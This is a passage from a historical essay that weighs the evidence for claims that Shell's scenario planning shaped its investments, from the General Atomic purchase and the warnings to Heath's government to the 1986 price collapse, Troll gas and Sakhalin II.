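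Gulf bought out Shell's half in 1981, after Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices. Oil had by then reached $37 a barrel, far above anything in the 1971 scenarios, so low oil prices did not cause the failure. The planners had correctly expected oil to become more expensive, but Shell's investment also depended on how cheaply and quickly engineers could build a new kind of reactor, which correct reasoning about Iran and Saudi Arabia did not help them judge. In the year Shell bought its half, Wack's team was arguing that alternative fuels could not arrive before the 1980s.

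This decision comes closer to passing the four tests than any other credited to Shell's oil scenarios. Shell's planners wrote the relevant scenario about two years before the purchase. The year, seller and outcome of the purchase are known, though Jefferson calls it costly without giving the price. The evidence that the scenario influenced the purchase is weaker, because it consists of former planners' recollections. Davidson had an interest in his department's reputation, and Jefferson joined the company only after the purchase. Still, Jefferson presents the purchase as an expensive failure, which a planner looking for credit would be unlikely to choose.

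Other companies' investments also suggest that Shell might have made a similar purchase without its scenarios. Gulf owned the business without having had them, and other energy companies had invested in nuclear power because ordinary forecasts showed it growing. Even so, we can conclude with moderate confidence that scenario work changed this decision.

The popular story leaves out the General Atomic purchase. Wack, who held that the 1971 scenarios led to no action, does not mention it. Kleiner regrets that Shell ignored scenarios that might have saved it from "extremely costly failed investments" in the 1970s and 1980s, but scenario work had probably encouraged the failed investment in General Atomic.

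Later scenario books show the planners changing their minds about nuclear power. The June 1975 book described alternative energy programmes as consisting largely of "empty words and paper tigers" when utilities were deferring or cancelling nuclear plants. In January 1976 the planners added a "nuclear disappointment" case, although they still expected nuclear power to supply almost half of electricity by 1990. Four months later they projected that nuclear power would triple by 1980, but warned that the projection was very sensitive to their assumed growth rate. Shell withdrew its support for nuclear power in 1978, three years after the planners had put their doubts in writing, but a manager who wanted to stay in the business could have found encouragement in the same series of books.

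Davidson's claim also covers coal, but he names no mine and gives no sum. The planners noted in June 1975 that little had happened in the coal sector, and Jefferson writes that enthusiasm for coal waned that year. The public record does not show whether the scenarios changed Shell's coal investments.

Shell moved into metals too early for the scenarios of the 1970s to have caused it. Fosbrook, citing the history that Shell commissioned, dates Shell's hasty entry into nuclear power, coal and metals to the mid-1960s. Shell made its main metals purchase, the Dutch company Billiton, in 1970. Newland's 1967 study could have influenced that purchase, since it advised Shell to depend less on oil. But the strategies that Fosbrook quotes from the study involved businesses on the fringe of the oil industry, including more investment in chemicals.

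### Chemicals in 1975

Eight years later, orders had picked up after the recession, and Shell's chemicals division was considering a major expansion. Jefferson, a scenario planner, met the division's planners and advised holding back, arguing that customers were only refilling their warehouses.

The difference matters to a company deciding whether to build a plant. Suppose a plastics manufacturer uses 100 tonnes of a chemical each month. In a recession it runs down its stock and orders 80 tonnes. When it rebuilds the stock it orders 120. The supplier's sales jump by half, although the manufacturer still uses 100 tonnes a month. Once the warehouse is full, orders fall back to 100.

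Jefferson says that he convinced the chemicals planners and that the medium-term scenarios helped. His claim is more specific than most because it gives a year, a division and an argument. But he is the only witness, he does not name a project that Shell dropped, and he gives most of the credit to his own persuasion. An economist with figures on customers' stocks could have made the same case without any scenarios. His recollection is not enough to establish whether the scenarios changed the decision, though Shell's chemicals files might be.

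### What the other oil companies did

Shell was not alone in seeing trouble ahead. Kleiner writes that when Wack and Newland began working together in 1971, they agreed that everybody in the oil industry knew the existing order was about to break down, and that nobody was prepared to act. In 1972, President Nixon acknowledged a coming fuel shortage. Turnbull notes that other oil companies also warned the governments of consuming countries.

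*Ghost in a Shell* dates BP's study of OPEC supply restrictions to 1967, but in the same passage mentions the oil companies' recent defeat by OPEC in Tehran, which happened in early 1971. The study may therefore be several years later than 1967, though it would still have come before the shock.

If foresight was common, the case for Shell's scenarios depends on whether Shell acted differently. Kleiner cites its financial results as evidence that it did. In the late 1960s, when Shell's finances were relatively weak, *Forbes* called it the "Ugly Sister" of the big oil companies. It went on to become one of the industry's two leaders, alongside Exxon, which had also taken an interest in Hudson's *The Year 2000*. This comparison can't separate the effect of the scenarios from the effects of good fields, good refineries or good luck.

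Rising prices also enriched companies that had prepared nothing. Shell had excellent results in 1974, but so did other companies. The international oil companies made spectacular profits after 1973 from what Shell's planners called the "OPEC gift". The profits were so large that governments considered intervening, and Britain's Labour Party discussed nationalising the industry.

Wilkinson and Kupers found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies, even for the 1970s oil crises. They conclude that scenarios written for a particular project or country did lead to better decisions, but that global scenarios, the kind Wack's team presented in 1972 and 1973, did so only indirectly. Both think highly of scenario planning, so the admission carries some weight.

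### How the reputation was made

Shell's own people published two articles before Wack's, and they claimed little for the scenarios in either. Hans DuMoulin and John Eyre, who worked on energy economics at Shell, wrote in *Energy Economics* in 1979 that scenarios were a set of working hypotheses about growth, oil supply and social attitudes. A year later the *Harvard Business Review* published a lecture by André Bénard, a Shell managing director, who recommended scenarios as a better way than forecasts to make people think about the future.

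Wack taught at Harvard Business School in 1983 and 1984, after retiring from Shell. According to Fosbrook, his former colleague Napier Collyns arranged for the *Review* to publish his two articles. Wack admitted in his text that few managers had acted on the 1972 scenarios, but a busy reader could easily remember only the editors' preface, which credited the planners with preparing the managers.

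Collyns and Schwartz helped found the Global Business Network in California, in 1987 according to Fosbrook and in 1988 according to Andersson, who also counts Wack among the founders. It brought together executives, scientists, artists and academics as each consulting project required, and its methods included role-playing and improvised dance. Because the network sold scenarios, the story of Shell and the oil crisis was also an advertisement for its services.

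Kleiner's first piece on Wack was for a 1989 trial issue of the business magazine *Currency*. Its editor, Harriet Rubin, wanted to publish business thinkers who rebelled against the status quo. She had considered articles on General Motors, Dow Chemical and Amtrak, but dropped those and kept the one on Shell. The magazine did not survive, but the Global Business Network reprinted the article and gave it to the companies it wrote scenarios for. Collyns had suggested the subject while he was doing public relations for Shell in New York, when the company faced legal action in the United States over toxic waste.

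Kleiner gave Wack's spiritual teachers much of the credit for his foresight. He described Wack's search for "remarkable people", a phrase that readers connected with the mystic G. I. Gurdjieff, whom Wack had known in wartime Paris. Wack told Kleiner in an interview that he meant unusually good observers, and that the phrase had nothing mystical about it.

The story then reached much larger audiences through books. Kleiner helped Peter Senge, a management theorist at MIT, finish *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), a bestseller that linked Shell's fortunes to its planners' attention to mental models. Schwartz's own book followed in 1991. His authority came from leading Shell's scenario team, but he did that in the early 1980s. He was working at the Stanford Research Institute in the mid-1970s, so he had not witnessed the decisions of 1973.

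By the early 2000s, according to a US government report cited by Wilkinson and Kupers, 85 per cent of the scenario studies it surveyed used Shell's method or one derived from it. Shell itself endorsed the story that it had anticipated the oil crises. Its 2013 book on forty years of scenarios has a chapter entitled "Shell's 1973 oil shock scenario success". Wilkinson and Kupers called that story a mythology the same year.

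### What the historians make of it

Fosbrook calls any direct connection between the scenarios and Shell's improved strategy or profits "questionable", and focuses on why so many companies believed in one. Fosbrook argues that executives who could not calculate the future wanted a person to trust, and that journalists, publishers and consultants presented Wack as that person. This explains the scenarios' reputation well, but it is less informative about what Shell's managers did.

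Fosbrook goes too far in writing that historians and former planners have "established" that the scenarios played no specific role in anticipating the crises. In 2022 Jefferson, one of the former planners cited for this, called Shell's ability to use alternative futures "a huge advantage" and described investments that followed from it. Fosbrook also points to the 1967 study as evidence that Shell's planners were already thinking about diversification. But that study came from Newland's group, so it weakens the case for crediting Wack while still leaving some credit for the scenario work that began before he arrived.

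Fosbrook also quotes Wilkinson and Kupers, who call the evidence for a direct connection between the scenarios and strategy "circumstantial, at best". Their book reports complaints from inside Shell that the scenarios had wasted very large sums by encouraging "a race down blind alleys". The people who complained must have believed that the scenarios affected spending. Shell's investment in General Atomic fits their description.

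Shell's commissioned history is more cautious than the management books. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, Keetie Sluyterman, who wrote the volume covering the years from 1973, thinks Shell was perhaps quicker than other companies to notice changes in markets and culture. She does not claim that noticing sooner led to better investments. Andersson objects that historians paid by Shell helped turn the scenarios into a brand and played down the criticism in their own work.

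Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* that Shell wrote scenarios to answer OPEC and the Club of Rome. If so, they were largely a means of shaping opinion outside the company. They let Shell present futures in which an international oil company served everyone's interest, at a time when governments were tempted to regulate. A 1979 planning document supports her reading. It describes how to find out where Shell could "overcome firm resistance to a project" and how to involve local people early enough to calm their protests. If the scenarios were meant to persuade, a lack of cancelled refineries would not show that they had failed.

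Her evidence is stronger for the late 1970s than for the years before the shock. She writes that the 1967 exercise taught Shell to use scenarios to "cultivate good relations with governments", but the document she quotes dates from 1984, when planners had reason to describe their early work in light of what it later became. She also credits the Rapids work with directing Shell's exploration towards Africa, particularly the Niger Delta. But the interviews in which planners encouraged managers to look for new areas began in 1974, and Shell was already operating in Nigeria, where Newland had worked before he became a planner.

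Turnbull accepts much of Fosbrook's account of how the reputation arose, but concludes from Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company. Collyns and Wilkinson gave the papers to Oxford's business school from a collection previously kept in a Global Business Network office in The Hague. The collection therefore holds what planners kept, and is unlikely to include a full record of how Shell approved its refineries and tankers. Turnbull most fully documents the forecasts' influence on the directors' decision to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries, where he could compare the planners' papers with British government files.

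## Shell's warning to the British government, 1971 to 1974

Wack wrote that Shell's directors decided to warn the governments of oil-importing countries after his presentation of September 1972. Shell had started warning the British government a year earlier, and Turnbull found records of the warnings in government files. *‘Governing in Hard Times’* (Hughes 2012) uses some of the same files to study how Edward Heath's Conservative government handled emergencies. Neither historian relies on the memories of Shell's planners for most of the story, so this episode is a better test of the scenarios than most of what happened inside the company.

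### A trusted insider

After winning the 1970 election, Heath set up the Central Policy Review Staff, a Cabinet Office unit of twelve to twenty people advising him and his ministers on questions that cut across departments. Victor Rothschild, a biologist who had recently retired as Shell's research director, led it. Its staff also included Tony Fish, a Shell chemist and strategist, and Ian Read, who was on secondment from the company. Rothschild gave Shell easier access to the prime minister than most outsiders had.

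On 21 September 1971 Rothschild wrote to one of Heath's colleagues about a Shell study of oil supply that he considered "dynamite". Barran, the chairman of Shell's British parent company, met Heath on 5 October. Turnbull once dates the meeting to September, but he cites minutes of 5 October, and Hughes cites a note of the same date.

Barran told Heath to expect a major world energy crisis between 1980 and 1995. He said demand for energy would outgrow supply, oil would have to fill the gap, and the Middle Eastern producers would gain bargaining power. Group Planning had worked on the question since Barran asked for a forecast in 1970. The planners expected oil demand to double by 1985 and thought a "sellers' cartel for energy" was likely to form. In both historians' accounts, Heath heard about a single expected future, which is closer to a forecast than a set of scenarios. Jefferson, however,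 remembers the meeting as a discussion of Shell's scenario work.

He had already heard something similar from BP. *Caught in Transition* (Kuiken, 2014) reports that he had lunch on 14 February 1971 with BP's chairman, Eric Drake, who told him that oil had become "a political problem for Governments" and that the companies could do no more. In March the Foreign Office proposed a fundamental review of oil policy. Officials were therefore already worried, and Barran's warning added a date and a forecast.

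Rothschild followed it up on 10 November with a memorandum, "Oil Economics and Supplies", which he called a "Child's Guide". He argued that the exporters could take more money for each barrel and probably would, and that this would damage Britain's balance of payments and weaken the pound. He wanted more coal, faster development of North Sea oil and more nuclear power. He also proposed trying to "divide the oil producing countries", though he thought nothing available in the 1970s would do more than ease the problem. Turnbull describes the memorandum as an annotated version of the arguments in Shell's paper on oil and the world economy, but Shell issued that paper eighteen months later, so Rothschild must have worked from something earlier.

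Heath replied that the Department of Trade and Industry was preparing an authoritative study of energy policy. He feared that Rothschild's pessimism would confuse ministers, and by 24 November his office had shelved the memorandum. Hughes found that a version did go to Heath, the department and the defence secretary, Lord Carrington, but it included only Rothschild's warnings and not his recommendations.

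### A rival forecast and an interested witness

The Treasury and the Department of Trade and Industry expected oil prices to fall because they thought companies would find new sources of energy and extract more from existing oilfields. The department was responsible for energy, so its forecast had an official standing that Rothschild's did not, and a minister who preferred good news could accept it without appearing careless.

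Turnbull may draw the contrast too sharply. Kuiken quotes a government paper of April 1972 accepting that "the days of cheap imported oil" were over, and he shows that throughout the 1960s officials expected exporters to demand tougher terms. Much of the central civil service seems to have accepted the direction of change but disagreed about its size and speed.

Officials also had good reason to be wary of Shell. In 1971 Group Planning expected governments to "regulate the operations of oil companies" to secure supplies, limit pollution and control costs. Turnbull argues that Shell's executives agreed to warn governments because they feared such regulation and wanted ministers to choose policies that did the company less harm. They also feared nationalisation. Producing countries were taking over their oil industries, and in 1967 a Labour Party study group had proposed a state corporation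 for North Sea gas and any oil found there.

Shell's preferred remedy was for importing countries to save energy and develop alternatives to oil. That would show exporters that their customers had other options, and it would leave the oil trade in private hands. The advice served Shell's interests, because losing some sales was better than losing control of the business. It therefore doesn't merit the extra trust usually given to advice that goes against the adviser's interests.

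Officials had just seen how self-serving oil companies' advice could be. The companies had long maintained that Britain must tax and regulate the North Sea lightly to attract investment. In 1971 the government auctioned fifteen blocks of seabed as an experiment and received 78 bids. The highest bids came to £37 million, far more than officials had expected. Some of the civil servants who were asking BP and Shell for help with oil security were soon also working out how to tax them more heavily.

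A warning is weaker evidence when the person giving it would probably give it even if no crisis were coming. Suppose an official in 1971 thought there was a 30 per cent chance of an oil crisis, and that Shell was 90 per cent likely to warn of a crisis if one was coming and 60 per cent likely to do so if none was, because warning served its interests. Out of 100 such situations, Shell would give 27 true warnings and 42 false ones, so its warning should raise the official's estimate only to 39 per cent. A warning from a disinterested analyst, who was just as likely to warn of a real crisis but only 15 per cent likely to warn when none was coming, should raise it to 72 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how an official could reasonably discount a warning that turned out to be right.

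The proper response was to check the warning against other sources, which was difficult because the government got most of its technical data on oil from BP and Shell. Walter Levy, an American oil analyst who advised the government informally, gave similar warnings. But he valued his relations with the oil companies, and officials kept his role quiet to protect those relations.

The Saudi oil minister had publicly made part of the planners' argument about the exporters' interests, so officials could have checked some of it without trusting anyone. But Turnbull does not mention it among the arguments that Barran and Rothschild put to Heath.

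In June 1972 Rothschild complained to Heath that leaving matters to the oil companies was out of date, partly because their interests were "not necessarily identical" with those of governments. He also proposed an organisation of oil-importing countries to face OPEC. Because he did not simply speak for Shell, he was probably a more credible messenger than Barran.

### Three prices for 1985

Heath let the Review Staff prepare its own report on energy, *An Energy Policy for Britain*, which was ready in May 1973. Oil then cost about $2.20 a barrel, and the report had three cases for the 1985 price, in 1972 money.

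| Price of a barrel | What it was |
|---|---|
| $3.75 | The EASY case, for 1985 |
| $6.00 | The SCARCE case, for 1985 |
| $6.15 | The highest price in Shell's January 1973 scenario book |
| $9.00 | The CRISIS case, for 1985 |
| $5.11 | The official Gulf price from 16 October 1973 |
| $11.65 | The official price that OPEC set in December 1973 |

Turnbull emphasises that Shell's warning now appeared as the civil service's own finding. Ministers could compare two Whitehall estimates, instead of weighing a department's forecast against an oil company's. But in his script for briefing Heath on 8 May, Rothschild wrote that the most alarming number came from a major international oil company. "$9 a barrel is not a CPRS joke", he wrote, using the unit's initials.

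He did not name the company in the passage that Hughes quotes. It may have been Shell, but $9 was almost 50% higher than the highest price in Shell's latest scenario book. Turnbull says that the three prices resembled those Barran had mentioned in 1971. If so, Barran had mentioned prices well above those in his planners' January 1971 paper. The link between Shell's warning and the Review Staff's report is therefore strong, but nobody has shown that the prices came from Shell's scenarios.

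Two former members of the Review Staff later wrote that ministers listened to the briefing with disbelief and that many rejected the report. The official record shows a more favourable response. Heath wrote on Rothschild's covering letter that the report needed "urgent treatment" by the Department of Trade and Industry. On 15 May the Cabinet's Economic Strategy Committee discussed the report alongside a paper by Peter Walker, the trade and industry secretary. Walker conceded there were good reasons to prefer the Review Staff's price estimate to his own department's, and the committee adopted SCARCE.

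This was a change of mind for the minister, whose officials had been more optimistic. He also chose the middle case, which let ministers accept a much higher price without planning for a crisis. Turnbull writes that the report warned of an imminent crisis, but Hughes points out that its prices were for 1985. A minister who believed the whole report would therefore have thought he had about twelve years to prepare.

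### Coal, electricity and inflation

Rothschild's staff recommended that the government stop closing coal mines, explore for more fossil fuel on land and at sea, and adapt power stations to burn either oil or coal. They also wanted electricity prices to reflect production costs. Each measure would make Britain less dependent on imported oil, but the measures would interfere with the government's other policies.

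Coal miners had gone on strike in January 1972, and Heath had given in after declaring a state of emergency. Keeping more mines open would strengthen their union, whose pay claims ministers blamed for inflation. The cabinet secretary, Burke Trend, wrote beside the coal proposal "with all that this implies for economic and social policy".

The electricity proposal met a similar objection. The state generating board had sold electricity below cost since 1948 to hold down inflation, and in November 1972 Heath had introduced legal limits on wages and prices. George Corti, a Treasury economist, warned that higher electricity prices would add to inflation and force the Treasury to revise its budget. He also feared that the government would lose control over long-term energy investment. In July 1973 Rothschild assured him that the Review Staff did not intend to move to market pricing.

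International action also made little progress. BP, Shell and Levy all urged the importing countries to form a bloc to negotiate with OPEC. According to Kuiken, a cabinet committee spent 1972 on this idea and finished in January 1973 with dire warnings and few proposals. Ministers and officials feared angering the exporters and did not want to share North Sea oil with other countries in an emergency. In August 1973 a senior official, Robert Marshall, complained that much effort had gone in "with remarkably little to show for it".

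Until May 1973 the Department of Trade and Industry was sceptical because its officials did not expect prices to rise so far. Disbelief does not explain why so little happened after Walker accepted the higher figure. Ministers had much to lose by acting, because the obvious measures would help the miners' union or raise prices during a campaign against inflation. In this sense they were captured, although their reasons were neither corrupt nor foolish. It is also possible that they weighed a price rise expected by 1985 against inflation in 1973 and reasonably put inflation first. Only five months passed before the shock, too little time to tell these explanations apart.

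By October 1973 the power stations held a record 20 million tons of coal, enough for twelve weeks of normal winter use. Ministers had ordered this because of the 1972 strike and would have done so without Shell's warning. In June 1973 they also set up a task force on oil supplies under Carrington, prompted by fears about Libya. In July its members warned that another round of serious fighting between Israel and the Arab countries could shut down Arab oil, but they thought a major war was unlikely at the time. Of the warnings the government received, theirs came closest to describing the October crisis, and it was based more on Middle Eastern politics than on Shell's supply figures.

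### After the shock

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Ten days later the Gulf exporters raised the official price of oil by 70 per cent, and the next day Arab producers announced cuts in output. They classed Britain as a "friendly" country entitled to its usual supply.

On 21 October Heath summoned Drake and Frank McFadzean, Barran's successor, to Chequers, the prime minister's country house. Kuiken (2013), in *Empires of Energy*, writes that Heath asked them to put Britain's needs ahead of their other customers'. They refused unless he took legal steps to release them from their contracts. He would not, because that would publicly break ranks with other importing countries. The oil companies meant to share the shortage evenly among their customers, so even a country the exporters had chosen to spare would lose oil. Petrini (2016), in *Oil*, calls the conversation "stormy".

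The companies had not deceived Heath. Drake had told officials on 4 October that the companies' independence was important, and Heath's civil servants had advised him against asking. But the meeting confirmed that Rothschild had been right about the companies' interests, though Shell had also been right about the danger.

On 6 December Davidson, the head of Group Planning, came to Whitehall at Rothschild's invitation to explain the crisis and Shell's suggested remedies. He later recalled that Sir William Armstrong, the head of the civil service, slept through most of the talk, and that the message got through only over lunch. No other witness supports the story, and Davidson had an interest in presenting his department as ignored and then vindicated. It is more plausible, however, because Armstrong was under great strain, with the miners banning overtime and the government rationing its own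 use of fuel. The briefing came two months after the crisis began, too late to serve as a warning.

The Review Staff had less influence over what followed. Davis, in *Prime Ministers & Civil Service Reform 1960-74*, finds that it had two years of great influence and that Heath's government sidelined it in the government's last weeks. In January 1974 Heath put most industry on a three-day week to save electricity and created a Department of Energy. According to Hansard (1974), the official record of Parliament, an MP asked on 17 January whether the Review Staff would make a comprehensive study of Britain's energy problems. The minister, Patrick Jenkin, answered that these were now matters for the new department, which would consult the Review Staff. Heath called an election for February and lost.

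One piece of the Review Staff's work did reach the next government. In February 1973 Rothschild returned from the United States enthusiastic about research on saving energy, and Heath asked for a study. Ian Read, the secondee from Shell, ran it. His November 1973 draft offered "no solution to the immediate crisis", because large savings would require severe limits on what people could do.

The version published in 1974 was more hopeful. Labour's energy secretary, Eric Varley, used its estimate that a 10 per cent cut in fuel use would save £600 million a year without lowering living standards. He announced that electricity prices would rise by 15 per cent for households and 5 per cent for industry, which would save £200 million a year in subsidies. His government also paid for research on wave power and electric vehicles, and for a "Save it!" publicity campaign.

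Varley's price rises resembled what Rothschild's staff had proposed a year earlier, but by then the price of oil had quadrupled and any government would have had to reconsider cheap electricity. Labour still kept price controls on energy because it feared inflation. Some of the study's other conclusions were cautious. *Pointed brevity*, an article in the road hauliers' magazine Commercial Motor, welcomed the study's finding that moving freight from road to rail would save too little energy to be worth considering.

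Turnbull argues that the study also helped establish the idea that free prices save energy best, and that Conservative ministers used this idea in the 1980s to justify privatising the electricity industry. He shows that the arguments were similar, but much of the thinking came from elsewhere. Rothschild brought some of it from America, and Peter Rogers, a colleague on the Review Staff, drew on a paper by Harry Johnson, a free-market economist in London. Shell wanted the same outcome, but this is weak evidence that its scenarios helped bring it about.

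### What the warning changed

The evidence for this episode is better in several respects than the evidence for the refineries and tankers that Shell supposedly cancelled. Many documents from before the crisis survive, including the note of Barran's meeting, Rothschild's memorandum and the three price cases. The Economic Strategy Committee's adoption of SCARCE on 15 May 1973 is a dated decision by named people. Officials with no stake in Shell's reputation kept the minutes, and two historians have read them separately.

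But the committee decided only which oil price to assume. Neither Turnbull nor Hughes identifies a power station, a mine or a contract that the government approved before October 1973 because of that assumption. The best comparison is with the Department of Trade and Industry, which did not use the Review Staff's cases and expected lower prices until its minister gave way, suggesting that the warning affected the official assumption. BP, Levy and the Foreign Office had also reached gloomy conclusions without Shell's scenarios, so another warning might have had the same effect. A comparison with other governments that Shell warned would help, but both historians concentrate on Britain.

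Shell's warning changed what ministers paid attention to and the oil price they assumed, but not what Britain built, bought or stored before the shock. Historians have searched the open files and found no larger decision, which is evidence against the claim that Shell had prepared the government. Hughes is right to dispute the view that ministers ignored the warnings, because they did take them seriously. But Barran had told them to expect the crisis between 1980 and 1995. Even if they had trusted him completely in October 1971 and spent the next two years planning nuclear power stations and new mines, almost none would have been working when the oil price rose.

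## Shell, the 1986 oil price fall and Russian gas

Kleiner's profile of Wack in strategy+business credits Shell's scenarios with alerting the directors in advance to the 1973 oil shock, the collapse of the oil market in 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. Such a run of successes would be hard to put down to luck, but the most detailed academic study of Shell's later decisions makes a more modest claim, that scenarios helped managers recognise changes nobody at Shell had foreseen.

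### The stock sale of 1981

After Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, many oil companies built up stocks in case supplies ran short. The editors who introduced Wack's 1985 article wrote that Shell sold its surplus in 1981, before a glut developed and prices collapsed. They did not name a scenario, give a quantity or identify who decided to sell. The management scholar David Teece (2022) repeated the story in nearly the same words in *In a World Undergoing Seismic Change, Corporations Need to Think Long-Term*, but wrote that Shell sold "just before" the glut. He added no evidence.

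The editors were writing when oil still cost about $28 a barrel, so by a collapse they must have meant the slide from about $37 in 1981. Selling early in that slide would have saved money, but a company could have had an ordinary reason to sell, because interest rates were very high in 1981. At 15 per cent, keeping a $35 barrel in a tank for a year cost $5.25 in interest, plus storage, so even a treasurer who expected prices to stay level would have wanted to sell.

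Oil stock figures for 1981 would show whether Shell sold before its rivals, and a planning paper from 1980 or 1981 describing a glut would link the sale to scenarios. Until someone produces both, we cannot judge the claim.

### Rehearsing oil at $16

In 1984 Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which oil cost $15 a barrel, a little over half the price at the time. Managers replied that they would think about it once the planners told them when the price would fall, how far, and for how long. No planner could honestly answer those questions, so the discussion could not start.

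Arie de Geus, who then ran Group Planning, described how the planners got round this in "Planning as Learning" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1988). The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* gives a fuller version, based on his recollections. In 1985 the planners gathered Shell's top managers and told them to imagine that it was April 1986 and that oil had fallen to $16. The managers had to say, without debating whether the price would fall, what their government would do, what their competitors would do, and what, if anything, they would do themselves.

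De Geus says that these discussions led Shell to put 150 engineers to work on a cheaper oil platform. Managers could approve that without believing oil would fall to $16, because a cheaper platform would help whether or not the price fell, and Shell risked only the engineers' time. In an invented example, a field costs $20 a barrel to develop and run with a standard platform and $14 with a cheaper one. If oil stays at $28, both make money and the cheaper one makes $6 a barrel more. If oil falls to $16, the standard platform loses $4 a barrel and the cheaper one still earns $2.

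The price did collapse, falling to $10 by April 1986 according to de Geus. Gately (1986), in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse*, puts it at about $12 in the first half of the year and discusses why the fall came as a surprise. The exercise was therefore much closer to events than the 1973 scenarios had been, although both accounts of the exercise were written after the collapse.

De Geus also says that while Shell's competitors announced layoffs and slowed investment, Shell announced two new North Sea oil fields and gave its operating companies more freedom. Other companies certainly laid off workers. In *Crash of 86 Left Permanent Scars*, published by the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, an industry veteran remembers companies each cutting thousands of jobs, and some tens of thousands. We can't tell from this how many jobs Shell cut.

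The two fields are also weak evidence. Shell must have found and appraised them well before the spring of 1986. In British waters it shared its fields equally with Exxon's subsidiary Esso, so if these two were there, a rival that had not taken part in the exercise agreed to the same investment.

The claim about the engineers is the most useful part of the story, because Shell's staffing records could confirm or refute it. For now it rests on the account of Arie de Geus, who was arguing for his own ideas about learning. His *Learning as the Essence of Decision-Taking Processes* presents the 1988 article as partly a contribution to a debate with colleagues at Shell, many of whom were sceptical of those ideas. The exercise may well have changed a decision, but the public evidence is not enough to establish that it did.

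Arie de Geus' *Strategy Reviews as Learning* describes an internal consultancy that helped some 40 of Shell's operating companies and business units over four years. The consultants interviewed managers in private, fed their views back to them anonymously and helped each team build a shared picture of its problem. The teams liked the service so much that top management worried they were giving up responsibility for their own decisions, and many difficult decisions did follow. But when the planners checked two or three years later, they found "not a trace" of the more systematic methods. De Geus reported this against his own interest, and it counts against the idea that one good exercise permanently changes how managers decide.

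### Gorbachev and the Troll field

Peter Schwartz headed Shell's scenario planning from 1982 to 1986, according to Long Now Foundation biographical notes. His best-known story from those years concerns Troll, a giant gas field discovered off Norway in 1979. Gas sellers normally need long contracts before they build, because a pipeline ties them to the same buyers for decades. If cheap Soviet gas reached western Europe, an expensive Norwegian field could lose money for a generation.

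In 1983, Shell's planners wrote two global scenarios, "Incrementalism" and "The Greening of Russia". In the second, an almost unknown man came to power and a vast economic and political restructuring followed, driven by pressures that had been building for years. Soviet specialists in government agencies reportedly told Shell this was as plausible as a fairy story.

*Planning for Multiple Futures* (O'Keefe, 2000) summarises the rest of the story from Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View*. In this account, Shell asked for scenarios in which the price of gas might fall. The team identified a few obscure politicians whose rise would signal a Soviet opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev. When he began to rise, Shell acted on the signal and avoided "disastrous investment decisions". Gorbachev was not that obscure, because he had been a full member of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's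 inner circle, since 1980. O'Keefe does not name any investment that Shell avoided.

The Norwegian evidence makes it hard to see how Troll could have been one. Eide's *Troll gas to the continent*, a history for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, draws on Statoil's board minutes, its chief executive's memoirs and Shell's published history of the field. Statoil, the state oil company, led the sale for a group that included Shell's Norwegian subsidiary, Norske Shell. On 30 May 1986, fourteen months after Gorbachev became Soviet leader, the group agreed to sell gas worth roughly 500 billion kroner to buyers in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium. Norway's parliament approved the development that December.

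So Shell did not stay out of Troll. The scenario may still have made Shell more careful about costs and price. The sellers promised price cuts, and Statoil wanted a quick deal because it feared cheaper suppliers. But Eide attributes the cuts to market conditions and the buyers' demands, and does not mention Shell's scenarios. Norske Shell may have argued for lower prices inside the sellers' group, but only its own papers could confirm that.

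Competition from Soviet gas was also an open political issue before the scenario existed. Eide's *Americans look to Norwegian gas* describes a large contract that several west European countries signed with the Soviet Union in 1981, to the dismay of the United States. In November 1982 a US National Security Council directive called for faster development of Norwegian gas as an alternative. Norwegian officials refused to hurry, citing the 300-metre water depth and falling energy prices. These circumstances are enough to explain caution about Troll without reference to Gorbachev.

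The 1983 scenario was strikingly prescient about Soviet politics, but the claim that Shell escaped a disastrous investment looks like credit given in hindsight.

Shell's 2013 anniversary book extends the claim to eastern Europe, where it says Shell opened refineries while closing or selling some in the west. The book does not name the refineries, and any oil company could see the new markets after the Berlin Wall fell.

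### Sakhalin and the events nobody foresaw

Shell's next large bet on Russian gas is much better documented. Vecchiato (2019), in *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, followed Shell's business in Russia from 1994 to 2016, using company documents, speeches, press reports and 26 interviews. The interviews, mostly one to two hours long, took place between 2002 and 2010, and the interviewees included scenario planners, managing directors and outside experts. He searched the material for phrases such as "our scenarios indicate", grouped the beliefs they expressed, and compared these with the dates of Shell's investments and with what rivals did.

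The case centres on Sakhalin II, an oil and gas project off Russia's Pacific coast. Shell signed the contract under President Yeltsin in 1994 and developed the oil first. By 2002 it had to decide whether to spend an expected $10 billion on the gas, including pipelines across the island and a plant to liquefy gas for export by ship. In Shell's global scenarios that year, gas became the world's main energy source under "Business Class", while oil kept its lead for another two decades under "Prism". In its scenarios for Russia, President Putin's government either welcomed foreign investors, as Yeltsin's had, or became more nationalist.

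In early 2003 Shell asked the Russian government for a letter promising to honour the 1994 contract. It received the letter and in May began the gas project. Then came events that, Vecchiato finds, the scenarios had missed:

- The state took control of the gas company Gazprom and gave it a monopoly on gas exports.
- Police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the owner of the oil company Yukos, which the authorities then broke up.
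- The project's expected cost doubled to $20 billion.
- In September 2006 the government suspended the project's environmental licences and threatened criminal prosecution.

Shell had agreed in June 2005 to swap a quarter of the project for half of a Gazprom field, but the deal stalled over the rising costs. In December 2006 Shell gave in and, with its partners, sold Gazprom just over half of the project for $7.45 billion, which reduced Shell's own share from 55 to 27.5 per cent. The allegations then stopped, and exports began in 2009. ExxonMobil, in the neighbouring Sakhalin I project, refused to sell its gas to Gazprom at regulated prices and was still bargaining in late 2017. Vecchiato concludes that Shell's managers had learned from the scenarios to see gas infrastructure as the prize and the Russian state as the main obstacle, and therefore understood the unforeseen events quickly and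 accepted a deal that secured the project.

Vecchiato's evidence has strengths. The interviews began before most of the events, and the 2002 scenario text survives in quotation. In November 2002 a Shell executive, Steve McVeigh, warned publicly that Russian laws and draft laws threatened the company's rights. But McVeigh was reacting to legislation that any competent lawyer in Moscow would have known about without scenarios. Shell had also run a liquefied gas plant in Brunei since 1972, so its managers could judge the value of such plants from experience as well as from scenarios. Many of the statements about gas that Vecchiato quotes come from conference speeches by an executive who had a commercial interest in promoting it.

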